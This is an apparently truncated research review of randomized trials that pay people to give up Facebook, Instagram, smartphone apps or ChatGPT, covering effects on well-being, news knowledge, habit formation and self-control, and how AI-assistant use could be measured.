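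In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants could pay real money, up to just under $0.50, to use an AI tool on a task that earned them $0.50 if they succeeded. Participants who bid $0.25 thought the tool was likely enough to succeed to justify that price. Their bids did not measure how much they would miss the tool if they lost it for a month.

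Subscriptions also involve real money, and nearly all the paying consumers in the card data spent $30 a month or less. However, these payments show what people will pay for a better version when a free one is available. Someone who pays nothing may still want a lot of money to give up the free version. Offering people real money to stop using AI gets closer to measuring the loss from withdrawal. Zhao and colleagues did this in a two-week trial, offering $40 a week. Because everyone got the same offer, the trial could show who would accept that amount but not the minimum each person would accept.

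### No price for giving up a companion

No published study appears to have measured what people who already use an AI companion would need to be paid to give it up. The US survey comes closest to covering this group. About a fifth of its respondents used AI for "self-expression", a questionnaire category that includes chitchat, relationships and role play. These respondents were about 4 percentage points less likely to accept an offer than similar users who didn't use AI this way, but the evidence for this difference is weak, and the category also includes people who just play games.

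In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) studied interest in AI companions among 1,989 Americans recruited online. They showed each person descriptions of AI products that varied in price, privacy and purpose, and used the answers to work out how much each feature mattered. Of the five purposes, practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance.

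Participants also thought other people were more interested than they themselves were, and the gap was larger for the less popular purposes. The researchers attribute this to stigma, which they think makes people understate how much they want companions. After correcting for stigma, they estimate that a free romantic companion would have a positive consumer surplus. The correction assumes this explanation is right, but participants may have reported their own interest honestly and overestimated other people's.

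Even a perfect measure of interest in a new companion would not show what an existing user would lose. Someone who finds the idea of an AI partner unappealing might feel differently after a year of talking to one every evening. If stigma affects the answers, a survey of existing users could also miss the most attached users, because they may be the least willing to say they have a companion.

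## What happened to people paid to leave Facebook and Instagram

In the autumn of 2018, researchers offered 580 Americans $102 to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left freed up about an hour a day, knew less about the news and felt slightly better on average than people who stayed. A much larger trial two years later found a smaller improvement in mood.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott and colleagues showed 1.9 million Facebook users an advertisement offering "an easy $30" for a study of internet browsing. About 32,000 clicked on it, and 2,743 eventually received an offer to leave Facebook. The trial compared the 61 percent of these people who had said they would leave for less than $102. Of this group, 580 got an offer of $102 and 1,081 got an offer of $0.

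Before anyone saw an offer, the researchers asked everyone to deactivate for 24 hours. People who found this too much trouble could drop out while the two groups were still alike, and 154 people left the study before seeing their offer.

The treatment group could keep using Messenger, Facebook's chat service, so they could still message their friends there. A program checked their profile pages about four times a day and emailed anyone whose account was active. The treatment group's accounts were deactivated in 90 percent of checks, compared with 2 percent in the control group. Most of the lapses came from a few people who had changed their minds. Only 7 people in the treatment group and 17 in the control group failed to finish the final survey, so dropout can hardly have biased the results.

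The control group reported using Facebook for an hour a day. People who left reported spending more time watching television alone, doing other things alone such as cooking or reading, and seeing friends and family. They also reported that they did not spend the hour on other websites and that they used other social media less. The increase in time with friends and family was 0.16 standard deviations, about the same as for watching television alone. When the researchers asked participants to list the friends they had met in person in the past week, the treatment group did not name significantly more than the control group.

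People who left Facebook also spent eight fewer minutes a day on news, a drop of 15 percent, and did not make up for the loss with newspapers or television. An index of news knowledge, which combines a quiz with questions about how closely people followed politics, fell by 0.19 standard deviations. The fall in the quiz score alone was small, at 0.14 points from the control group's 7.26 out of 10. People's views on political issues became less polarized, with the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrinking by about 8 percent.

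Overall well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. On a seven-point happiness scale, the average rose by 0.12 from 4.47. Deactivation had no clear effect on how people said they felt at that moment when asked by daily text message. Comparing heavy and light Facebook users in the same sample would have given a larger estimate, 0.23 standard deviations, probably in part because unhappy people spend more time on the site.

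Participants had very different experiences. One "was way less stressed", while another, who spends a lot of time alone, "felt very cut off from people that I like". The average benefit was larger for people who were less happy at the start and for those who socialized less offline. That is a little surprising, since these people might seem to need Facebook most.

A month after the trial, the treatment group reported using the Facebook app for about 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 22 or 23 percent depending on the calculation. This figure relies heavily on people's own estimates. Among iPhone users, who copied the number from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8 percent and could have been due to chance. Account records, which are more convincing, show that 11 percent of the treatment group was still off Facebook a week after the payments stopped,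 compared with 3 percent of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 and 2.5 percent. Later experiments used temporary payments to examine whether such lasting reductions are evidence of habit.

### Six weeks before the 2020 election

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe two simultaneous trials before the 2020 US presidential election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. Meta, which owns both platforms, placed the invitations at the top of people's feeds and deactivated the accounts. Several authors worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the company could not block publication.

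Everyone in the trials had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week. The researchers randomly chose 27 percent to stay away for six weeks, for $150. The rest formed the control group and stayed away for only the first week, for $25.

Like the single day away in 2018, the week away gave the control group less reason to quit the trial, or to answer the survey differently, because they had missed out. But it also meant that the trial measured the effect of five additional weeks away. If most of the benefit came from the first week and lasted, both groups would have had it, and the comparison would not show it. The final survey reduced this problem by asking how people had felt over the past four weeks, when the control group had been back online for some time.

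People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. Allcott and colleagues (2026) give the same estimates in the journal version. Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the change is equivalent to 4 people in 100 moving one step on a five-step scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

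The Instagram result is less certain. Its p-value of 0.016 would be statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested 61 outcomes, and with that many, a few are likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.14, above their threshold of 0.05.

The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as hypotheses for another trial.

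About a quarter of participants let the researchers track app use on their phones. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. These results contradict what the 2018 participants reported, which was that they spent less time on other social media, but the tracked figures are probably more reliable. David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that it was "remarkable" that people felt better even though they had moved to other social media.

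The 2020 trial therefore measured what happens when people swap one app for others. A trial that removed one chatbot but left its competitors available would have the same limitation.

Researchers have also tried removing most of the substitutes at once, by blocking mobile internet for two weeks. Participants used their phones less, their well-being and mental health improved, and their attention improved by as much as it declines over ten years of aging. The researchers describe the gain in mental health as larger than that from antidepressants. These effects are much larger than those in the Facebook trials, but blocking mobile internet removes everything from news to games, so they can't be attributed to any one app.

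### Smaller trials and pooled results

*The Economic Effects of Facebook* (Mosquera, Odunowo and colleagues, 2020) studied US college students who gave up Facebook for a week. According to the appendix by Allcott and colleagues, 1,765 people began the study, but only 151 entered the randomized comparison and finished it. Their well-being improved by 0.02 standard deviations. With about 75 people per group and no adjustment for earlier answers, the confidence interval would be roughly ±0.32, so a trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.09.

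| Trial | People analyzed | Time away | Control group | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 1 day away | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 6 weeks | 1 week away | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 6 weeks | 1 week away | 0.041 |
| Mosquera and colleagues | 151 | 1 week | Kept using Facebook | 0.02 |

When the 2020 team pooled seven earlier trials, including Mosquera's and their own from 2018, the average improvement was 0.11, almost twice their new Facebook estimate. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a trial with 140 people. Small trials may be more likely to be published if their results are striking, which would inflate the average. Some trials also had serious dropout problems. In a Danish trial of a week without Facebook, 26 percent of the control group dropped out, compared with 12 percent of those who gave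 it up.

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have reached different results. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) found small benefits of 0.17 standard deviations on positive measures such as life satisfaction and 0.18 on negative measures such as depressive symptoms. PsyPost describes another meta-analysis, of ten studies with 4,674 people in total, that found no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction.

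Part of the disagreement comes from which studies each team included. Burnell and colleagues included studies of people who only cut down, while the second team included only studies of complete abstinence and analyzed each outcome separately. The second team therefore had fewer studies for each estimate, and an effect as small as the one in the 2020 trial could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

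The analyses also differ on how long a break should last. The analysis of ten studies found that a four-week break helped no more than a one-week break. Another, of 19 studies, found that people needed at least a week to benefit and suggested that about three weeks was best.

An earlier meta-analysis of 27 experiments, by the psychologist Chris Ferguson, found no overall effect distinguishable from zero. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published by After Babel, criticizes his methods. A related critique, *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, published by Shores of Academia, argues that he mixed very short breaks, in which people may feel worse because of withdrawal, with longer ones that help.

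Withdrawal is a reasonable possibility, but critics who sort the studies after seeing the results may find a pattern that is only chance. The 2018 trial offers little support for withdrawal. Responses to its text messages showed no significant effect in any week, and the estimates were, if anything, most favorable in the first week.

Another problem with studies that only ask people to cut down is that participants may not do it. In four experiments published in 2026, with more than 870 young adults in total, some participants were told to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Dolan (2026) reports in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* that the limits did not improve mental health, but most people ignored them. In the experiment with the 60-minute limit, more than half of those told to cut back did not meet the target on any of the 21 days, even with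 daily reminders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. These experiments show that instructions do not work very well, but they reveal little about what happens when people actually stop. Payment and verification are expensive, but a trial without them may have almost no participants who abstain.

Most of this evidence is from the United States and Western Europe. In Brazil, researchers had people give up multimedia on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. Participants recalled fewer false rumors, but their well-being did not change significantly, according to *Deactivation Experiment*, a web page from CSMaP, a research center at New York University.

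A much larger project could show how much the results vary between countries. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial in which people reduce their social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries. *Nature* accepted the design before the main data collection, scheduled for 2026, so publication will not depend on whether the results are striking. The team has withheld its pilot results because it wants to test whether experts and the public can predict the outcome.

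### Can the results be trusted?

Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. When Allcott and colleagues asked people at the end of the 2018 trial whether they thought the researchers had an agenda, 62 percent in each group saw no particular agenda or were not sure. The effects were also similar among people who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement in mood, although an effect of 0.06 or 0.09 is small enough that even a slight bias would matter.

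A harder problem is that the 2018 comparison left out the 39 percent of users who wanted $102 or more to deactivate, and they may have had the most to lose. Within the sample, the effects of deactivation did not differ systematically between people who wanted more money and people who wanted less, or between heavy and light users. The same is probably true of someone who wanted $120, but this is much less certain for someone who wanted $600. The 2020 trial had almost the same cutoff, $25 a week. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed it, mostly because few people click on such invitations.

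Four weeks may also be too short to show the lasting effects of leaving. After a few months, people could find other sources of news, which would reduce one drawback of leaving, or lose touch with friends, which would add another. The 2018 text messages showed no trend, which suggests that the effect on mood was not changing quickly. The longer trial in 2020 found a smaller effect, but it took place during a pandemic and a presidential election and used a different control group, so the difference is weak evidence about duration.

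Both trials also removed individuals from a network that everyone else kept using, so neither shows what would happen if everyone left. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch make much the same argument about teenagers as Bursztyn and colleagues made about students, and call social media a "collective action trap", according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied whole communities, using the fact that Facebook reached different US colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. They estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, close to the improvement among individuals who left in 2018. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Facebook had no news feed and far fewer users when it reached the colleges.

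Australia's ban on social media for under-16s is a more recent test, and it applies to a whole age group at once. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*, notes that Australia introduced the ban without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. Because teenagers were not randomly assigned to the ban, researchers will have to separate its effects from those of everything else that changed at the same time.

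### Why people wanted money for something that was good for them

In 2018, about 80 percent of the treatment group said deactivating had been good for them, but the group still wanted substantial payments to stay away for another four weeks.

The 80 percent figure may overstate how much participants benefited. They rated their deactivation on an 11-point scale from bad to good, with zero in the middle. The treatment group averaged 2.3 points on the good side, while the control group, who had been away for only a day, averaged 1.9. A day away cannot have done people almost as much good as a month, so the ratings probably reflect a general approval of taking breaks as well as what people experienced.

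The two questions also covered different periods, since the rating was about the past month and the price was for the next one. Someone can be glad to have had a month off and still not want a second, especially if they keep missing invitations and family news. People would want to be paid to continue many things that are good for them, such as a strict diet.

Participants seem to have become more aware of both Facebook's benefits and its harms, as they wrote more about each than the control group did. They were also more likely to say that Facebook helps people follow the news, and slightly more likely to think that people would miss it. These answers fit research cited by Allcott and colleagues suggesting that well-being surveys do not capture everything people are trying to achieve when they make decisions.

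Another reading is that the prices are unreliable, since they can easily change with how researchers ask the question. Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether prices or survey answers should count for more.

A researcher could call the same four weeks off Facebook a large gain or a loss, depending on whether they convert the effect on well-being into money or use the payment participants demanded to leave. In the 2018 sample, leaving raised well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, the same as the difference associated with an additional $30,000 of yearly income, or about $2,300 over four weeks. By that conversion, leaving would be worth $2,300 to the average participant, who instead demanded money to do it. The conversion is not a serious estimate, because income is only weakly related to happiness, so even a tiny change in mood converts to a large sum.

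Nearly nine in ten members of the treatment group were back on Facebook a week after the payments ended. They may have returned because they valued it or because they could not resist it, so their return does not settle the matter either. Either way, the price is probably the better guide to how strongly users would object to losing a service, even if the surveys better predict how they would feel a month later.

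## Measuring habit and self-control with temporary payments

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott and colleagues, 2022) studies how much of people's smartphone use comes from habit and weak self-control. The researchers paid some users to spend less time on six apps for three weeks, and gave some a tool for limiting their own use. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of the time participants spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment itself showed a reduction of about half that size, and the rest of the estimate comes from a model of how habits build up.

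### The economic definition of addiction

Economists call a behavior an addiction only when it involves both habit formation and self-control problems. Brushing one's teeth every night is not an addiction because people have no wish to stop, and neither is overeating at a wedding once a year, because that lapse of self-control is not a habit.

This definition does not depend on a medical diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues note in their June 2026 policy brief that the DSM-5, the main US manual of mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but does not list social media addiction.

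Heavy use of a habit-forming product can also be a sensible choice. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described people who know that using something now will make them want it more later, take this into account, and may still decide that heavy use is worth it. The model in *Digital Addiction* allows for such people, but also for people who give in to temptation or ignore their habits when deciding how much to use.

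### The experiment

The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones in spring 2020, using advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Their analysis covers 1,933 people. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard that recorded the app on screen every five seconds, so the results do not depend on people's memories.

The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Together these took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The paper calls this social media use, although it includes everything people did in their phone browsers.

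The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other:

- **Bonus.** They offered a quarter of participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. The period lasted 20 days, so this came to $2.50 for each hour. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it started.
- **Limits.** They gave 60 percent of participants a version of Phone Dashboard with optional daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could extend the limit at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit.

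Participants also predicted how much they would use the apps in later periods. The researchers picked one prediction at random and paid $1 or $5 if it was within 15 minutes of the person's actual daily use.

Just before telling people which groups they were in, the researchers asked anyone who might not finish to leave. Only about 6 percent of people dropped out after learning their groups, at similar rates across the groups.

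### Habit and temptation in symbols

The model represents habit as a stock, s, which measures how strongly past use still affects a person. The stock in each three-week period is a fixed share, ρ, of the previous period's stock and use combined:

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

Here x is daily use. If ρ is 0.3, using the apps for 10 extra minutes a day in one period adds 3 minutes to the stock in the next. If ρ is zero, past use has no effect.

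The benefit that people get from the apps grows with use, but each additional minute is worth less than the one before. Extra minutes are worth more to people with a larger habit stock. A quadratic formula expresses this in dollars:

u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

The first term makes additional use less valuable, because η is negative. ζ is how much habit increases the desire to use the apps. φ covers effects of past use that do not depend on current use, such as lasting friendships or tiredness. ξ is the value of the first moments of use to someone with no habit. p is the price of an hour of use, which is normally zero but was $2.50 in lost payments for people in the bonus group.

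Temptation, γ, is the extra value that an hour of use seems to have in the moment but did not have when the person planned the day. People choose as if their benefit were u + γx. Perceived temptation, γ̃, is the temptation they expect. It equals γ for a person who knows exactly how tempted she will be, and zero for a person who expects to keep to every plan, whom economists call naive.

The strength of projection bias is α. People value the future as a weighted average:

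α × (future benefit with today's habit) + (1 − α) × (future benefit with the habit they predict)

With α = 0, people fully consider how today's use will change what they want later. With α = 1, they ignore this. The main version of the model assumes α = 1, which makes the solution simple. People keep using the apps until another moment no longer seems worth it, at

x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η)

### What each comparison measures

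Before the results came in, Allcott and colleagues published a plan that matched parts of the experiment to parts of the model.

| Comparison | Difference in daily use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus group and control group, before payments began | 5 minutes less | Projection bias (α) |
| Same groups, during the three weeks of payments | 56 minutes less | Response to price (η) |
| Same groups, first three weeks after payments | 19 minutes less | Habit (ρ and ζ) |
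| Same groups, next three weeks | 12 minutes less | Habit (ρ and ζ) |
| People with and without the limits tool, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes less | Temptation (γ) |
| Control group's actual and predicted use | 6 minutes more than predicted | Naivety (γ − γ̃) |

Use fell by 56 minutes during the payments, which shows that 39 percent of participants' use was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. Each dollar per hour reduced use by about 22 minutes, which gives a conversion rate between money and time. The fall is not evidence of addiction, since people use less of most things when the price goes up.

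The effect of habit appeared after the payments ended, when neither group lost money by using the apps. The bonus group still used them less than the other group, but the difference shrank over time.

Researchers can test whether people act on what they know about their habits by looking at the weeks before the bonus. Someone who did would start cutting down early to make the later reduction easier. The model predicts that participants without projection bias would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day. Participants actually cut it by 5 minutes, mostly in the first half of the period, when preparing for the bonus should have mattered least. In the second half, they cut it by only 2 minutes, and the researchers used data from that half to estimate α at about 0.90.

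Participants nevertheless predicted their own habits well. They expected the bonus to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and knew that part of the reduction would last. They seem to have understood habit formation without acting on it. Asking chatbot users in a survey whether they know they are forming a habit could therefore be a poor way to learn whether they take it into account.

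### Why people set limits on themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it harder to abandon a plan later. Someone who can always stop when she intends to has no use for one. If many people choose a commitment device without any reward, they probably have self-control problems and know it.

About 89 percent of participants who had the tool used it at some point to set limits below their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. If they had stuck to their limits, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day. It fell by only 22 minutes, or 16 percent, mainly because they kept extending the limits.

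The researchers also measured how much people valued the tool by giving them a list of choices between keeping it for three more weeks and being paid various amounts to lose it. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool, and a fifth would have given up more than $10. About four in ten would have given up nothing. The choices counted for only a few randomly selected people, but participants did not know who they were.

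The researchers expressed temptation in dollars by calculating the hourly price that would have cut use as much as the limits did. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Each dollar per hour cut use by 22 minutes a day, so the equivalent price is about $1.09 an hour. This assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely given how often people extended them, so the true figure may be higher.

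People in the control group were somewhat naive about their future use. They underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. By the same conversion, participants foresaw about three quarters of the temptation they would face. This matters for any voluntary tool, because people who do not expect to overuse an app have no reason to limit it.

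Limits on some apps can also push people toward others. People shifted about 12 of the minutes they saved each day to phone apps they were less likely to have limited. The bonus caused no detectable shift of this kind, and the researchers do not know why.

Only 5 percent of participants were already using an app to limit their phone use. The researchers suggest that existing tools may be too easy to evade, that people may not know about them, or that the time lost to phone use may not be worth much. Their surveys guided participants through setting limits, and they expect the study's tool would have had less effect without this help.

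### How 22 minutes becomes 48

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes, but the researchers attribute 48 minutes of use to self-control problems. The difference comes from habit, because someone who resists temptation today will have a weaker habit tomorrow and so will use the apps less even without the limits.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a similar result. It uses the rounded figures and assumes that people ignore their future habits when they choose (α = 1).

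1. Use fell by 56 minutes during the payments, which lowered the next period's habit stock by 56ρ. Let λ be the number of minutes by which use falls when the stock falls by one. Use was 19 minutes lower in that period, so 56λρ = 19, and λρ = 0.339.
2. In the following period, the stock was lower by ρ(56ρ + 19), and use was 12 minutes lower. This means that 0.339 × (56ρ + 19) = 12, which gives ρ ≈ 0.29 and λ ≈ 1.16.
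3. If use stays constant, the stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.41, times daily use. A permanent reduction of X minutes therefore lowers the stock by 0.41X. That in turn lowers use by 1.16 × 0.41X, or 0.48X.
4. The total reduction is the direct effect of the limits plus the effect of the weaker habit, so X = 22 + 0.48X. The solution is X ≈ 42 minutes, and the long-run multiplier is 42/22, or about 1.9.

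Putting ρ and λ back into the first two steps reproduces the falls of 19 and 12 minutes. The paper's estimate is 48 minutes mainly because it starts from the 24-minute reduction in the first three weeks, before habits had time to change, instead of the 12-week average of 22 minutes. Dividing 48 by the 153 minutes of daily use gives 31 percent.

The multiplier is much less certain than the 22 minutes. The paper's 95 percent confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.11 to 0.49. If everything else in the simplified calculation stays the same, the 22 minutes becomes 35 minutes at the lower bound and 67 at the upper.

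The model also fails to match one of the experiment's results. If weaker habits add to the effect of the limits, the reduction should have grown from 24 minutes to about 41 by the last three weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. Both are possible. The evidence that self-control problems exist is strong, but nobody observed a reduction of 48 minutes, and the 31 percent is an extrapolation that could be well off in either direction.

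### When a lasting reduction is not a habit

People might use an app less after a paid break for reasons other than a weaker habit. A participant may have discovered that she sleeps better when she reads a book in bed. She may have started walking after dinner, or her friends may have stopped messaging her on Instagram because she was slow to answer. The researchers acknowledge that learning followed by forgetting, or connections with friends that weaken with neglect, could produce the same pattern as their habit stock.

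What would help someone use an app less depends on the explanation. If the participant only needed to learn that she prefers books, a few days away from the app might be enough, or a friend might be able to convince her. But a habit triggered by seeing the phone on the bedside table could return as soon as the phone is back there.

People paid to stop using an AI assistant may also use it less afterward because they have regained skills. A programmer who works without his assistant for three weeks, for example, may get better at finding bugs himself. A researcher could mistake the resulting drop in use for a weaker habit. Testing his skills without the assistant before and after the paid period would help distinguish the two explanations.

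The researchers count only some habitual use as overuse. In the model, removing habit formation would cut use by 75 minutes a day, about half the total. Habit makes people worse off when it amplifies use they would not have chosen in advance.

The loss from unplanned use rises from almost nothing for the first minutes of the day to $1.09 an hour for the last, so it averages about half that rate. Over 24 minutes a day, this comes to 22 cents, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 people would have given up to keep the limits. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues scale this loss up to 254 million US social media users and get about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. Their calculation leaves out φ, the lasting effects of past use, because the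 experiment could not measure them. For example, people who cut down for a year might gain peace of mind or lose touch with friends.

### The authors' view in 2026

The brief repeats the estimate that about a third of social media use comes from self-control problems, but puts more weight on the differences between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The brief therefore suggests that tools people can choose for themselves may work better than uniform restrictions, at least for adults.

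They also list reasons why the 2020 results may be out of date or incomplete. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and included nobody under 18. They suspect that young people are more prone to habits and less aware of their self-control problems, though young people may also gain more from social media.

For adults, they favor commitment devices that leave some flexibility. A limit that nobody can lift may lead people to delete the tool, while one that they can lift with a tap does little. A short delay could be a good compromise, because people feel less tempted when deciding whether to use an app several minutes from now than when deciding whether to use it immediately. The experiment's comparison of different delays has not yet been published.

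They also propose a way to tell an addictive feature from an engaging one. Both increase the time people spend, but people choosing in advance would want to keep an engaging feature and restrict an addictive one. The same test could apply to a companion app that ends every reply with a question. Its developer could let users decide in the morning whether the character should ask these questions in the evening. If most users turned the questions off in advance but answered them whenever they appeared, the longer conversations would be a poor sign of the feature's value.

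### Why minutes are a poor measure of AI use

The experiment could carry over to AI companion apps with few changes, because talking to a companion takes up the user's time just as Instagram does. It would measure habit and self-control but not attachment, since a person can be deeply attached to a character they talk to for only ten minutes a day.

Work assistants are different because they can keep working after the user stops typing. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished or stopped for input. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes a few months earlier. In a later test, Anthropic let groups of agents run for 12 hours to build a computer game. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026)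 describes agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act.

Paying people for each hour they cut from their use of an AI assistant could reward them for relying on AI more. Suppose a programmer normally spends three hours a day with his assistant, and a researcher offers him the bonus from *Digital Addiction*. He switches to an agent that needs ten minutes of instructions each morning and then works alone until the afternoon. His own time with the AI falls by 2 hours and 50 minutes a day, which earns him about $142 over the three weeks, even though he now hands over more of his work.

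Average hours of use are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone how many tasks users delegated, or which of those tasks they could have done themselves.

Measuring the AI's work instead of the user's time creates other problems. The work could be measured in tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write and that providers count for billing. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding tasks done by agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat. Average token use also differed between problems by as much as 7 million. A programmer who delegated one hard problem would therefore seem far more dependent than a colleague who asked for help with every small one. Running time has a similar flaw, since a faster model would make the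 same user look less dependent.

A better measure might be how often people choose to use the AI when they have a task it could do. A habit would affect that choice, and each choice counts once, whether the agent then works for a minute or a day. Limits could apply to the same choice, for example by making a programmer wait five minutes before delegating a bug. An always-on agent would need a different test, because its user may have made only one decision to use it, months ago. Researchers could switch it off for a few weeks and see whether the user bothers to turn it back on.

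The trials would also have to distinguish AI use driven by habit from use driven by workload. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), developers at an Italian software company said that their use of AI depended on the project and the time available, and 47 percent disagreed that they felt strange without the tool. Their account is plausible, although people do not always notice their own habits and the study covered a single company that did not require anyone to use AI.

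Random assignment accounts for ordinary changes in workload, since both groups have busy and quiet weeks. It does not help if the payment itself leads people to reschedule their work. A programmer could put off the tasks that suit his assistant until the bonus ends and then delegate them all at once. His use would jump just as the researchers were checking whether the reduction had lasted, which could hide a weakened habit. A longer follow-up and a record of postponed tasks would make this easier to detect.

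In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, the result depended on the measure of AI use. Two weeks after the trial ended, people who had gone without AI for two weeks reported using it less than the control group did, but records from their ChatGPT accounts showed no significant difference.

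## A randomized trial of two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 306 regular ChatGPT users to go two weeks without AI assistants and 319 others to go one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, but its mood did not clearly change. A fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group, which makes the loneliness result less certain.

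Some of the researchers who ran the trial had already studied AI companions, but companionship is a small part of what people do with general assistants. In one analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The lead researcher, Dora Zhao, says in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that the team wanted to know whether mundane uses, such as drafting emails, also affect people's social lives.

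### How the trial worked

The researchers screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users on the survey website Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome, and be willing to abstain from AI for $40 a week. They invited the 1,250 people who qualified, and 625 entered the trial. Of these participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and 3.2 percent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

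Each participant's trial lasted five weeks:

1. In the first week, everyone answered a baseline survey and used AI as usual.
2. In the next two weeks, one group abstained for 14 days for $80. The control group abstained for one day for $5.71, which is the same daily rate. The brief pause, borrowed from the Facebook trials, made the purpose of the study harder to guess. Both groups could earn up to $22.25 for answering surveys.
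3. For the last two weeks, participants could use AI as much as they liked, and then they answered a follow-up survey.

A Chrome extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes messages sent from a phone or another browser. A single message during the break counted as a violation. Among people who finished, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the control group had no detected or admitted violations.

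### Less loneliness, but no clear change in mood

The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if abstaining had no effect.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
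| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |

Judging by the p-value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on loneliness runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly.

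The average difference in time spent socializing could have been due to chance, although the abstract lists it among the significant increases. The stronger evidence of an increase is that the gap between the groups widened from day to day, in both time spent socializing and number of interactions. People may have needed several days to rearrange their routines, in which case a study of a one-day outage would miss most of the change.

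Two weeks after the break, the loneliness gap was 0.16. The earlier estimate falls well within the confidence interval, which runs from about −0.30 to −0.03, and fewer people answered the later survey, so the result does not mean that the benefit grew. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break.

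All these outcomes are self-reported, and participants knew how long they had gone without AI. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be more sociable. But participants did not report a better mood, which they probably would have if they had simply wanted to please the researchers.

### Asking people instead of ChatGPT

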